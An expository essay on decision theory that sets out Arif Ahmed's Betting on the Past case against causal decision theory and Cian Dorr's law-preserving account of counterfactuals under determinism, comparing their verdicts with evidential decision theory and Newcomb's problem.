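# Betting on the Past: Arif Ahmed's case against causal decision theory and Cian Dorr's account of counterfactuals

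## What is Betting on the Past, and why does causal decision theory seem to get it wrong?

Betting on the Past is a problem in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when she is uncertain about the world. The Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed set it out in an article, *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014), and again, under its present name, in a book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). An agent who believes that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does must choose between two bets on what the distant past was like. Causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, seems to recommend the bet that she is sure to lose. Ahmed concluded that the theory is false. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016), by Cian Dorr of New York University, defends an account of what would have happened if an agent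 had acted differently. On that account, causal decision theory recommends the other bet. The dispute about rational choice therefore depends in part on metaphysics.

### Two theories of choice

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at any past time, together with the laws of nature, entails everything that happens. If determinism is true, no possible world shares our world's early history, obeys its laws and later differs from it. Whether our world is deterministic is an open question, and Dorr notes that many physicists take it seriously.

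Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news of their performance would be. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks them by the results you expect them to bring about. In the notation of Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, where Cr is the agent's credence (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1), O ranges over the possible outcomes and V(O) is the value of an outcome, the two theories score an act A as follows:

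EDT: Σ Cr(O | A) × V(O)

CDT: Σ Cr(A □→ O) × V(O)

The first formula weights each outcome by its probability given that you do A. The second weights it by your credence in the counterfactual conditional "if A had been so, O would have been so", which the box and arrow abbreviate. This version of CDT comes from Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Other versions don't use counterfactuals, but Ahmed argues that they all give the same advice about his bet.

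The two scores rank the options differently in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. Yesterday a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Suppose you are 99 per cent confident that she predicted correctly. EDT's formula values taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both at $11,000. CDT's formula uses the same credence that the million is there for both options, because your choice cannot affect the prediction. Whatever that credence is, taking both boxes comes out worth exactly $1,000 more.

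Philosophers still disagree about which answer is right. One-boxers point out that people who take one box end up rich. Two-boxers reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports, that the problem rewards irrationality, and that anyone who took one box would have done better by taking both.

### The bet

Alice firmly believes L, a specified system of deterministic laws. She can take Bet 1 by raising her hand or Bet 2 by lowering it. Both are bets on P, the proposition that the distant past was in a state which, together with L, entails that she takes Bet 2. She risks $1 to win $10 on Bet 1, and $10 to win $1 on Bet 2.

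| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

A causal theorist reasons that nothing Alice does now can affect the distant past. Let x be her credence in P, and hold it fixed across the two options:

Bet 1: 10x − (1 − x) = 11x − 1

Bet 2: x − 10(1 − x) = 11x − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever x is, because it pays $9 more than Bet 2 in each column of the table. Decision theorists say that Bet 1 dominates Bet 2.

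If L is true and Alice takes Bet 2, then the past and L entailed that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If L is true and she takes Bet 1, then the past and L entailed that instead, so P is false and she loses $1. She can win or lose $10 only if L is false. An agent certain of L is therefore certain that Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1. EDT weights outcomes by their probability given the act, so it values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at +$1, and recommends Bet 2.

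Alice need not be certain that P matches her choice. Suppose her credence that it does is r, whichever bet she takes. EDT then values Bet 1 at 10 − 11r and Bet 2 at 11r − 10, so it recommends Bet 2 whenever r exceeds 10/11, or about 91 per cent. CDT still values Bet 1 at $9 more than Bet 2, whatever r is.

### Ahmed's two premises

Ahmed's argument from this case has two main premises, that CDT prefers Bet 1 and that the rational choice is Bet 2. An archived draft titled *Causal Decision Theory is false* lays out the reasoning in detail. It has the same abstract as the article and nearly the same section headings.

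The first premise needs an account of which counterfactuals are true. Ahmed relies on David Lewis's, on which the nearest worlds where you act otherwise match the actual world until shortly before the act, then branch off through a "small miracle", a local exception to the actual laws. Because P is about the distant past, it is true at the nearest worlds where Alice raises her hand if and only if it is true at the nearest worlds where she lowers it. If she knows this, her credence in "if I took Bet 1, P would be true" must equal her credence in "if I took Bet 2, P would be true", and the $9 follows. Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014) why it matters what we hold fixed. The past and the laws are both outside your causal control, yet in a deterministic world they together entail what you do, so you cannot hold both fixed while varying the act. Ahmed's causal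 theorist holds the past fixed and lets the laws vary.

One objection is that the table is misleading, because Alice knows that two of its four cells will not come about. If they are crossed out, CDT recommends Bet 2. Ahmed replies that a believer in CDT has no right to cross them out. Using CDT means considering what would happen if you did something you will not in fact do. Before deciding, Alice has some credence that P is true, and in CDT that credence is also the weight on her winning $10 if she were to take Bet 1. Another objection is that Alice's act does influence the past, because a cause is anything an agent can use to control other events. Ahmed finds this incredible, because every human action would then be a cause of each of the ancient events that determined it. He allows that his argument does not work against someone who can accept that consequence.

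For the second premise Ahmed leans mostly on how obvious it looks. A bookmaker who offered these terms could be certain of making $1 from everyone who raised a hand, and could go on doing it indefinitely. He also redescribes the choice. Among the worlds that CDT treats as relevant, those where Bet 1 pays $10 are exactly those where a small miracle has occurred, so taking Bet 1 amounts to staking a dollar on a breach of the laws of nature, which Alice is certain will not happen. (Ahmed (2013), in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample*, had already built a separate problem, Betting on the Laws, in which the agent's choice concerns the laws directly.)

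Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor also has two outcomes that never occur, and two-boxers still take both boxes. Weirich (2015), reviewing *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, replies for causal theorists that Alice's taking Bet 1 is a sign that P is false, but if P is false, she would have lost even more by taking Bet 2. Ahmed answers first that belief in an infallible predictor is for "space cadets", a phrase he takes from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, whereas many sensible people believe in determinism. Second, intuitions about Newcomb's problem divide, but he reports that everyone he asked about his own case, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. They included causal theorists, who insisted that CDT must somehow agree. This poll was informal, and its value depends on what the respondents took P to be.

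### Free, though determined

This argument counts against CDT only if CDT is supposed to advise Alice. Ahmed assumes what he calls soft determinism, on which Alice is free to take either bet even though a true proposition about the remote past, together with the laws, determines which one she takes. She needs to be free only in the sense that deliberation has a point for her, so that a correct decision theory ought to be able to guide it.

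A defender of CDT could give up that assumption and say that Alice faces no real decision. Howard Sobel said roughly this about cases with infallible predictors, arguing that the agent cannot consistently think of both options as open. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that if determinism is true, this reasoning would abolish decisions altogether, because the past and the laws leave only one option open in every choice anyone makes. Ahmed similarly argues that people want decision theory to advise them on the choices they actually face, whether or not those choices are free in some more demanding sense.

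He adds that giving up determinism would not solve the problem. Suppose the laws are chancy, and that they make Alice 80 per cent confident that Q, some claim about the distant past, is true if she lowers her hand and false if she raises it. Raising pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if not; lowering pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if not. Raising is better by $2 whether or not Q is true, so CDT recommends it. But Alice should expect to lose 20 cents on average if she raises her hand and to gain 20 cents if she lowers it. This is less striking than a sure loss, and it looks much more like the ordinary Newcomb problem with a fallible predictor, where two-boxers are used to hearing that their choice is bad news.

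### Three readings of P

Ahmed first states P differently from the version above. His story begins with a slip of paper in the bookmaker's pocket, and P is the proposition that the past was such as to cause Alice to take Bet 2. Schwarz (2021), in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, argues that this wording spoils the example. If the past caused Alice to take Bet 2, then she takes Bet 2. So if she took Bet 1 instead, P would be false, which means that P is within her control. On this reading, CDT agrees with the popular verdict that she should take Bet 2, because taking Bet 2 would cause her to win and taking Bet 1 would cause her to lose.

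Ahmed treats the opening version of P as approximate and replaces it with the proposition that the past state of the world, together with the true laws of the actual world, entails that Alice takes Bet 2. Schwarz thinks that, on its most natural reading, this version is no improvement. The laws and a correct description of the past are both true, and truths cannot entail a falsehood. So if Alice had taken Bet 1, the laws and the past, whatever they would have been, could not have entailed that she took Bet 2. P would then have been false, so she again controls whether P is true.

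Ahmed saw this danger in the draft, where he stipulates that "the actual world" refers rigidly, meaning that it picks out our world even when we consider what would have happened in another. P then concerns only whether the ancient past was in one of the states that, by our laws, lead to Bet 2, and Alice's act no longer makes it false. Schwarz objects that people do not hear the offer that way. He compares it to a bet that everything is just as it actually is. In the ordinary sense, this cannot be false, so the bet is sure to win. Yet someone about to accept could reason that if she had bet against it instead, something would have been different from how things actually are, and so she would have won. This reasoning works only because the meaning of the words shifts from a triviality to a complete description of one particular world. People who find Bet 2 obviously the right choice may be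 judging the ordinary sense, while the calculation for CDT uses the rigid one.

The third reading, which Ahmed adopts in his book, removes the ambiguity by naming the laws. On this reading, P is the proposition that the past state together with L entails that Alice takes Bet 2, where L is a specific list of laws and not a description such as "whatever laws are true". Logic alone determines which past states have that consequence, so P is equivalent to a very long disjunction of hypotheses about the distant past, each specifying one possible state. P could be true even if L were false or Alice did not exist.

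### How the bet pays out

A second difficulty is how the bet would be settled. No bookmaker can inspect the microscopic state of the universe ten million years ago, so he will presumably watch Alice's hand. If she lowers it, he infers that P is true and pays her $1. If she raises it, he infers that P is false and collects $1. But then, as Schwarz points out, the payment depends on what she does and not on P. Lowering her hand causes her to gain a dollar and raising it causes her to lose one, so CDT correctly recommends Bet 2.

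Ahmed takes up the payment mechanism in a section of the published article that the draft lacks. His remedy, as Schwarz reports it, is to do without the bookmaker and let the agent care about P for its own sake. Alice wants it to be the case that the distant past was in one of those states, and she also happens to like raising her hand. This can reproduce the original table exactly. Start from −10, add 11 if P is true, and add 9 if she raises her hand: the four totals are 10, −1, 1 and −10. (A payer who worked out P from a complete record of the ancient past, drawn up before Alice chose, would in principle do as well.)

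The version that survives both points specifies L by name and ties the value of the outcome to P itself. This test is purer but less vivid, because there is no longer a bookmaker who takes a dollar from every hand-raiser. It is hard to say how many people in Ahmed's pubs would have shared his verdict on an agent who cares about the microphysics of 10 million BC, and Schwarz leans towards raising the hand. But an agent certain of L can still be certain that she will end up better off if she lowers her hand, and CDT still rates raising it 9 units higher, provided that P would have had the same truth-value whichever she did.

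## If you had acted otherwise in a deterministic world, what else would have been different?

Unlike Dorr's account of counterfactuals, Lewis's makes P independent of what Alice does with her hand. Dorr reaches his view through a puzzle unrelated to bets. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature together determine how often you blink. Suppose you had blinked once more than you did while reading the last sentence. It is natural to think that the distant past would still have been exactly as it was and that the laws would still have held, but if the world is deterministic, at least one of these thoughts is wrong.

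### The Counterfactual Consequence Argument

Dorr turns the puzzle into an argument with three premises. A "history-proposition", in his terms, gives the complete truth about what some initial stretch of the world's history was like in itself. He considers only "normal" people, who have working eyelids and no godlike powers, and who live long after the beginning of time in worlds without time travel. For any such person x and any time t in x's life:

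- *Past*: some true history-proposition would still have been true if x had blinked at t.
- *Laws*: every true law of nature would still have been true if x had blinked at t.
- *Closure*: if some propositions would have been true if x had blinked at t, then whatever they jointly entail would have been true too.

Dorr uses these to derive *Triviality*, the claim that if determinism is true, every truth would still have been true if x had blinked at t. The history-proposition that Past provides and all the laws would each have been true if x had blinked. Given determinism, they jointly entail every truth, so by Closure every truth would still have been true. If x did not in fact blink, that is one of the truths. It follows that if x had blinked, x would not have blinked.

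Dorr rejects Triviality because we can reason well about what would have happened in simple deterministic settings. Given a full description of some dominoes and a bell, we can work out which dominoes would ring the bell if they fell, and we do this in much the same way whether or not the laws governing them are deterministic. He keeps Closure because the argument needs only a modest form of it. Stronger forms have problems with impossible suppositions, such as "if I were a poached egg", and with infinite sets of premises. But the argument supposes only a blink, which is possible, and it needs only two premises, the history-proposition and the conjunction of the laws. Gallow gives up Closure instead in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*. Since Dorr keeps Closure and rejects Triviality, he must reject either Past or Laws.

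### Lewis's small miracle

Lewis gives up Laws. The main example of Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, is a deterministic world where President Nixon never presses the button that would launch a nuclear attack. If he had pressed it, there would have been a holocaust. On Lewis's theory this is true if, among the worlds where Nixon presses the button, those most similar to the actual one contain a holocaust. He compares four candidates:

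- History matches ours perfectly until just before the act. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, contrary to our laws, and the missiles fly.
- Nothing ever violates our laws, so history differs from ours at every time, however remote.
- History begins as in the first candidate, but a second small miracle stops the signal on its way to the rockets.
- A huge and varied miracle stops the signal and also wipes out every trace of what Nixon did, down to the fingerprint and the warmth in the wire.

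The counterfactual is true only if the first candidate counts as the closest, so Lewis ranks the respects of similarity. Avoiding large, widespread violations of law matters most, then maximising the region that perfectly matches our world, then avoiding small violations. Approximate match counts for little or nothing. Lewis works backwards to this ranking from counterfactuals we already accept, rather than claiming that it is intuitively obvious. On this ranking, a perfectly matching past outweighs a small miracle. The miracle breaks only the laws of our world, not those of the world where it happens, because a world's laws have no exceptions in that world.

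Lewis confines this account to what he calls the standard way of understanding counterfactuals. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask so soon after a quarrel. So one can argue that if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls this reasoning "back-tracking". He allows that its conclusion is true in a conversation that invites such reasoning, but we soon return to the standard reading, on which the quarrel still happened.

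Dorr argues that Past is false even on the standard reading of counterfactuals, on which someone standing at a tenth-floor window above concrete can truly say that she would have been killed if she had jumped. He does not rely on the easy backtracking argument that if determinism is true and you had blinked, that would have to have been because earlier conditions differed all the way back. He agrees that this sounds incontrovertible, but it may evoke a special reading of the conditional, and he thinks that "a miracle would have to have occurred" sounds just as obvious.

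### Almost the same history

We rely on facts about the past when we judge what would have happened if things had gone differently. For example, we might say that if John had skipped breakfast today, it would have been the first time in months, because he has in fact eaten breakfast every day for months. If the whole past would have been different, many such judgments seem likely to be false. Dorr replies that they only require the past to have been approximately the same. If John had skipped breakfast, particles in the distant past would have been in very slightly different positions, but he would still have eaten breakfast yesterday.

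Lewis had considered this possibility but doubted it, because small differences between deterministic worlds tend to grow into large ones. A world that obeyed our laws and differed from ours at all might not resemble ours for long. Dorr accepts that small differences grow quickly but denies that this rules out the worlds he needs.

His first argument is mathematical. Our best deterministic theories describe the world at each instant by a point p in a space of possible states, and they supply a function Φ, where Φ(x, p) is the state that follows p after x units of time. The function is continuous, which means roughly that small enough changes in the starting state make only small changes in the later one. Let d measure how dissimilar two states are. Then for any starting state p, any finite time T and any tolerance ε greater than zero, there is a region of states around p such that every state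 p′ in the region satisfies:

d(Φ(x, p′), Φ(x, p)) < ε, for every x from 0 to T

So a world with the same laws can stay as close as you like to ours for as long as you like, provided that it starts close enough and the past is finite. Suppose, for a simple example, that differences in position double every second. To stay within a millimetre of our world for 100 seconds, another world must start within 2⁻¹⁰⁰ millimetres of it, or roughly 10⁻³⁰ millimetres. That distance is tiny but greater than zero, and some possible starting states are even closer to ours.

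Continuity alone doesn't show that you blink in any of these worlds, since they might all lead to the act you actually performed. To show that you blink in some of them, Dorr appeals to the growth of small differences, which Lewis treated as an obstacle. In the toy case, a difference of one millimetre becomes about a thousand kilometres in the next thirty seconds, so worlds that are nearly indistinguishable until shortly before an act can differ enormously soon after it. On a real roulette wheel, where the ball lands depends so delicately on the initial conditions that any region of states above some microscopic size contains some that lead to each number. Dorr concludes that for every spin and every number on the wheel, there is a world that obeys our laws, stays very close to actual history until the spin, and has the ball land on that number. The firing of neurons also looks like a chancy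 process when we describe it at a higher level, so he expects some law-abiding worlds with almost exactly our past to include the pattern of firing that makes you blink.

This second step is less secure than the first. The states that could have evolved from a past like ours form a thin, intricately folded set, and nobody has proved that such a set contains every outcome found in an ordinary small region. Dorr relies on what he calls the Independence Conjecture. It concerns macrostates, which are groups of microscopic states that share features such as temperature and pressure. According to the conjecture, once we know the present macrostate, facts about past macrostates give us almost no further information about future ones. He doesn't expect a proof any time soon, even for a simple model. But the conjecture fits the behaviour of many chaotic systems, and physicists rely on something like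 it to derive very accurate equations for gases. Dorr also needs much less than the full conjecture, because he only has to show that suitable worlds exist, however small a share of the possibilities they make up.

The same considerations apply to very strange events. Dorr is confident that in some worlds with our laws and our macroscopic past, a series of freak puffs of air types out *Hamlet* on his keyboard. He does not think we should usually imagine such events when we consider a counterfactual. If Fred tells Mary on the telephone that he would hug her if he were there, we imagine that he travelled in some ordinary way, even though this requires an earlier departure from actual history than a freak gust of wind would.

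Comets are a harder case. "If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday afternoon, the United States would have been left without a president" seems right if the president and everyone in the line of succession were in the city. But no comet was close enough for a last-minute fluke to divert it there. Its path would have had to differ for weeks or even years, so astronomers would probably have seen it coming and had the city evacuated. Dorr offers two responses. One is to accept that the sentence is false and that our usual method of judging counterfactuals is unreliable for heavenly bodies. The other is to hold fixed only the approximate history of the Earth, and to suppose that odd movements of air deflected the comet's light whenever an astronomer was looking. The second response keeps the sentence true, but it requires an extraordinary series of coincidences that no ordinary speaker has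 in mind. Lewis's account is not obviously better, since a small miracle could not bring a distant comet to Washington overnight either.

Approximate match preserves the facts about the past that we ordinarily rely on, but not every fact that we can think about. Dorr credits Ahmed with pointing out that we can ask whether the state of the world a million years ago, together with L, entails a particular act. If L is true and would still have been true had we acted differently, the answer would have been different too. This matters for Ahmed's case because P is a proposition of this kind.

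### Does the present then cause the past?

If the early universe would have been different had you blinked, your not blinking may seem to be a cause of how the early universe was. Ahmed found this consequence incredible, and most people would agree with him. The objection assumes that counterfactual dependence is enough for causation, meaning that one event is a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first.

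Dorr replies that Lewis cannot use this objection, because on Lewis's own view the recent past depends on the present. Suppose a match lies a foot from the striking surface until t. If someone had struck it at t, it would have started moving toward the surface before t rather than crossing the gap instantly. Lewis therefore allows a short transition period before the act in which history would have been different. Lewis hopes that there is no definite fact about how the transition would have gone, since a definite dependence of the past on the present would be hard to distinguish from backward causation.

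Dorr argues that Lewis's account doesn't justify that hope. Suppose that a bomb explodes and the flimsy building around it collapses. A small miracle just before the explosion could prevent both events. For the bomb to explode and the building to stay up, the miracle would have to come earlier, because it takes time to move a bomb or prop up the walls. Lewis's ranking favours the later miracle, so his theory implies that if the building hadn't collapsed, the bomb wouldn't have exploded, even though the collapse didn't cause the explosion.

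A defender of the objection could hold history fixed right up to the moment of the act. Dorr imagines a day when he was in his kitchen from eleven until one. On this view, if he had begun driving to Princeton at noon, he would have jumped instantly from the kitchen to the car, and would probably have crashed from surprise. Further miracles could remove the surprise and every other awkward effect. But if a camera was filming the kitchen, the recording made at 11:59 would have to change at noon to show an empty room. Dorr's staying at home at noon would then count as a cause of the recording's later showing him in the kitchen at 11:59, when in fact both are effects of his earlier decision not to go.

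Dorr concludes that everyone should give up the claim that counterfactual dependence is enough for causation, whichever view they take of the laws. He adds that the long-range dependence in his own view is less troubling than the short-range kind because it involves only microscopic facts, and on many accounts macroscopic patterns determine the direction of causation. This is a good answer to the charge of backward causation.

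### Frank and Lavinia

Dorr's positive argument for his view begins with Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending L, which is simple, deterministic and true. Frank is debating Nancy, who wrongly believes the laws have isolated exceptions. On Lewis's view, if anything about the debate had been different, there would have been such an exception. So if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, his whole career would have been devoted to a mistake. If you had interrupted to tell him that his career was devoted to a mistake, you would have been right.

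These consequences are hard to believe. They concern not only the abstract question of whether laws have exceptions, but also the ordinary question of whether a man has wasted his working life. Dorr argues that we are not switching to a special reading when we reject them, because we easily combine this judgment with ordinary appeals to history. Suppose that in each of the last four debates only the defender of the true view had a glass of water. We would readily say that if we had given Frank one, this would have been the fifth such debate in a row.

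A believer in small miracles could answer that these judgments presuppose Laws. Dorr accepts that they may, and that they will not persuade someone who has wholeheartedly given up Laws. He is addressing people who find both Past and Laws plausible and want to know which would be worse to give up. For them, the argument would fail if equally compelling examples supported Past.

Such an example would need someone who had staked a career on a proposition about the early universe that, together with the laws, entails that there is no glass on the lectern. Stated in the language of physics, it would have to give an enormous number of quantities, such as the distances between particles, to an absurd number of decimal places. No human could formulate such a proposition, so we can only describe it indirectly. Dorr imagines Lavinia, who has devoted her career to the claim that the complete truth about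 the first million years of history, together with L, entails that there is no glass of water on this lectern during this debate. On Dorr's view, if someone had put a glass there, her career would have been a mistake. That is much easier to accept than the corresponding claim about Frank, since Lavinia chose to stake her life's work on what happens on one lectern. P has the same form as her claim, with Alice's bet in place of the glass.

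The contrast between Frank and Lavinia therefore rests on a difference in complexity. If there are deterministic laws, they are probably simple enough for people to state and believe, whereas the facts about the early universe that fix what someone does today are far too complicated for that. Dorr is inclined to say that if there are possible worlds with enormously complex laws and very simple initial conditions, then for those worlds we should hold the initial conditions fixed and let the laws vary.

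This has an odd consequence for simple facts about the past. Suppose that the universe began in a perfectly mirror-symmetric state and that its laws preserve the symmetry. Holding both facts fixed, we must say that if you had raised your hand, your mirror counterpart would have raised one too, although neither of you affects the other. Kment objected that this is false, and that the intuitions about Frank are therefore unreliable. Dorr accepts the consequence, and argues that we should extend principles from ordinary cases to exotic ones rather than the reverse. That method is reasonable, but the example shows that holding simple facts fixed can link things that seem quite independent.

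### Do counterfactuals have one standard reading?

Holguín and Teitel (2024), in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, think the dispute between Lewis and Dorr rests on a false assumption. Both sides assume that, backtracking aside, we hold fixed either the past or the laws when we evaluate ordinary counterfactuals. Holguín and Teitel argue that what we hold fixed varies with the conversation, and that neither principle holds.

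In some of their examples, we infer new laws from an imagined observation. Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in the nineteenth century with a spinning toothed wheel. One might say that if he had recorded the same results with a slightly faster wheel, light would have been slightly faster. In other examples, we ignore the laws. Someone who can throw a baseball at 40 miles an hour may say that if she threw one from New York towards Los Angeles, it would take about 70 hours to get there. She is ignoring gravity and air resistance for the whole journey, so her remark fits Lewis's single small miracle no better than Dorr's unbroken laws. The supposition itself is still compatible with the laws, because freak winds could in principle carry a ball across the continent.

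Holguín and Teitel also construct a rival case about Frank. If Nancy had come in, announced that she was a witch and pointed a wand at him, and he had flown around the room following its movements, then it seems his career would have been devoted to a mistake. His flight is also physically possible, given sufficiently bizarre gusts of wind, so if that conditional is true, Laws fails in at least one conversation. Holguín and Teitel accept that the glass of water case refutes Past as a principle for all contexts, but they deny that it establishes Laws.

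One could object that people who say such things are being careless and would take them back once someone mentioned gravity. Holguín and Teitel compare such remarks to "Everyone is at the meeting". If a pedant points out that Barack Obama is not there, the speaker will have to be more explicit, but her original remark was true because "everyone" meant everyone in the department.

Dorr never claimed that Laws holds on every reading. He could treat the witch and Fizeau's wheel examples much as Lewis treats Jim and Jack, since in each case we reason from an event back to whatever would best explain it. The baseball example is harder to treat this way, because the speaker isn't trying to explain anything. If Dorr excludes that reading as well, he needs a reason other than its conflict with Laws. Holguín and Teitel add that there is no sharp line between backtracking and standard readings. If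 we were at Wimbledon now, we would have made plans to go some time ago, so even on standard readings, part of the past would have been different.

These examples make it doubtful that English counterfactuals have a single standard reading for Dorr's theory to describe. They cast less doubt on his verdict about Frank's glass of water, which Holguín and Teitel share. Raising a hand is as mundane as putting a glass on a lectern, and gives us no more reason to imagine that L is false. A causal decision theorist can therefore use a law-preserving reading for Alice's choice without inventing a new kind of conditional. But if ordinary speech permits several readings, she also has to explain why this one should guide choice.

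## What does causal decision theory advise if the laws are held fixed and the past is not?

Dorr thinks law-preserving counterfactuals should guide choice because a causal theory that holds the past fixed gives absurd advice. His main example is Betting on the Laws, the other problem Ahmed devised against CDT. He mentions Betting on the Past only in a footnote, as a case that "can play a similar dialectical role".

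### Betting on the Laws

Alice is very confident, on good evidence, that L is true. She must either affirm L or deny it, and she cares only about speaking truly on this occasion. If speaking truly is worth 1 to her and speaking falsely is worth 0, CDT scores her options like this:

Affirm: Cr(Alice affirms L □→ L is true)

Deny: Cr(Alice denies L □→ L is false)

Suppose she agrees with Lewis that the distant past would have been the same whatever she did. She can then reason as follows:

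1. Suppose that L would be true if she affirmed it, and let H be the complete truth about early history in that situation.
2. Because L is deterministic, H and L together entail that she affirms L.
3. H concerns only the distant past, so H would also be true if she denied L.
4. If she denied L, then H and L could not both be true, since together they entail that she affirms it. H would be true, so L would be false.

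So whenever she would speak truly by affirming L, she would also speak truly by denying it. She must therefore be at least as confident that a denial would be true as that an affirmation would be. She must be more confident in the denial if she gives any credence to the possibility that L would be false either way. In that case, CDT requires her to deny a law that she firmly believes.

A table of the three relevant possibilities makes the result easier to see.

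| | If she affirmed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she will affirm it | speaks truly | speaks truly |
| L is true and she will deny it | speaks falsely | speaks falsely |
| L is false and would be false either way | speaks falsely | speaks truly |

The options differ only in the bottom row. If Alice's credence in L is 0.99, denying L scores 0.01 more than affirming it, however likely she thinks she is to do either. More evidence for L shrinks this margin but doesn't reverse it. Williamson and Sandgren (2021) say in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that, under CDT as it stands, you should deny Newtonian physics however confident you are that it is true.

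Predicting her own choice doesn't help Alice. If she follows the reasoning and becomes confident that she will deny L, she will be disappointed, because she will then expect to speak falsely. But she also thinks that she would speak falsely if she affirmed L, as in the middle row, so denying it still seems less bad to her.

In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz imagines how someone who followed this advice would have to explain herself to a colleague who affirmed L. She would say that she believes L, but that L would have been false if she had affirmed it, so her signal was bound to be false either way. She could add that the colleague should be grateful, because if she had affirmed L, the colleague's signal would have been false too.

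The law-preserving view blocks step 3. If L is true, it would still have been true whichever option Alice took, but early history would have been slightly different had she chosen differently. If L is false, we can assume it would have been false either way. Affirming L then scores 0.99 and denying it scores 0.01. In general, CDT on this view recommends affirming L whenever Alice thinks it is more likely to be true than false.

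### Lottery tickets and regrets

Dorr argues that holding the past fixed distorts everyday choices as well as unusual ones like Betting on the Laws. Frank, the defender of L from the earlier example, cares far more about not having devoted his career to a mistake than about anything else at stake when he leaves the house. He habitually buys ten lottery tickets whenever he goes out, so he expects to buy them today. If he also believes that the past would have been the same whatever he did, he must think that not buying them would require a breach of L, which would make his career a mistake. CDT therefore recommends buying the tickets. If he were instead confident that he would not buy them, CDT would recommend not buying them.

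Nancy's position is worse. Suppose Frank's arguments persuade her that L is true. She now believes her career was a mistake and wishes it had not been. On the fixed-past view, L would have been false if she had done anything other than what she actually does. She therefore always has most reason to do whatever she least expects. As soon as she becomes confident that she will choose one option, another becomes more attractive. Her only stable state is complete uncertainty about what she will do, which lasts until she surprises herself by acting.

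Dorr makes a similar point about regret. Suppose Mary forgets her passport, misses a conference, and meets the love of her life while waiting at the airport. Once she knows she would not otherwise have met him, she should be glad she forgot her passport. By the same reasoning, Frank could be glad of any foolish act he had done, because if he hadn't done it, he would have devoted his whole career to a mistake.

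These examples depend on Frank and Nancy caring intensely about whether L is true. But an agent's concern for her life's work should not affect whether she buys a lottery ticket, and on the law-preserving view it doesn't, because buying a ticket makes no difference to whether L is true. The arguments about choice also assume that CDT is correct, so they give a causal theorist a reason to hold the laws fixed but don't give an evidential theorist a reason to adopt CDT.

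### The verdict on Betting on the Past

Dorr does not work through Ahmed's other case, but his view implies that if L is true, it would still have been true whichever bet Alice took. If she had taken Bet 1, the distant past would have been in a state that leads by L to Bet 1, so P would have been false and she would have lost $1. If she had taken Bet 2, the distant past would have led by L to Bet 2, so P would have been true and she would have won $1. For an agent who is certain of L, CDT therefore assigns each bet the same value as EDT does and recommends Bet 2, as *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* also notes.

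To see how confident in L she needs to be, let c be her credence that L is true. Suppose, as an illustration, that if L is false, P does not depend on what she does, and let q be her credence in P in that case. The two bets are then worth:

Bet 1: −c + (1 − c)(11q − 1)

Bet 2: c + (1 − c)(11q − 10)

If L is true, Bet 2 is better by $2. If L is false, Bet 1 is better by $9, whatever q is. So Bet 2 is better overall when

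2c > 9(1 − c), that is, when c > 9/11

or about 82 per cent. At a credence of 0.9, Bet 2 is better by 90 cents. At 0.8, Bet 1 is better by 20 cents.

EDT has the same threshold if Alice's choice gives her no evidence about whether L is true and, on the supposition that L is false, no evidence about P. The probabilities given each act are then the same as the weights above. This threshold is consistent with the earlier result that EDT recommends Bet 2 only when Alice is more than 10/11 confident that P matches her choice, because it applies to c, her credence in L, and the earlier one applies to her credence in a match. If q is one half, P matches her choice for certain when L is true and half the time when L is false, so her credence in a match is c + (1 − c)/2. When c is 9/11, this equals 10/11.

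The supposition about what happens if L is false is a simplification. If some other deterministic system is true, then on Dorr's view the distant past would still have been slightly different had Alice chosen differently. Whether P would also have changed depends on how similar that system is to L. If the two systems usually agree about which past states lead to which bet, Bet 2 could remain the better choice at a lower credence in L.

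### Where the agreement with EDT ends

In Newcomb's problem, the law-preserving view recommends taking both boxes, as Lewis's view does and EDT does not. An ordinary predictor works from visible evidence, such as your past behaviour, so her prediction and the contents of the opaque box belong to the macroscopic history that Dorr keeps approximately fixed. If you had taken one box instead of two, the opaque box would still have held what it actually holds, so taking both is worth $1,000 more.

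P is different because it depends on the exact state of the world in the distant past. A displacement too small for anyone to notice can make P true or false, whereas changing the contents of the box would visibly change yesterday's events. Gallow notes in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024) that for most decisions it makes no difference whether the microscopic past depends on our choices. It matters in Ahmed's case only because Alice has bet on that past.

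For an agent who is highly confident of L, the theories compare as follows.

| | CDT, past held fixed | CDT, laws held fixed | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting on the Laws | deny L | affirm L | affirm L |
| Betting on the Past | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 2 |
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | both boxes | one box |

Only the middle column has both the two-boxer's answer to Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's answers to his own two cases. Dorr therefore thinks that Betting on the Laws and the standard arguments against EDT together support accepting both CDT and law-preserving counterfactuals.

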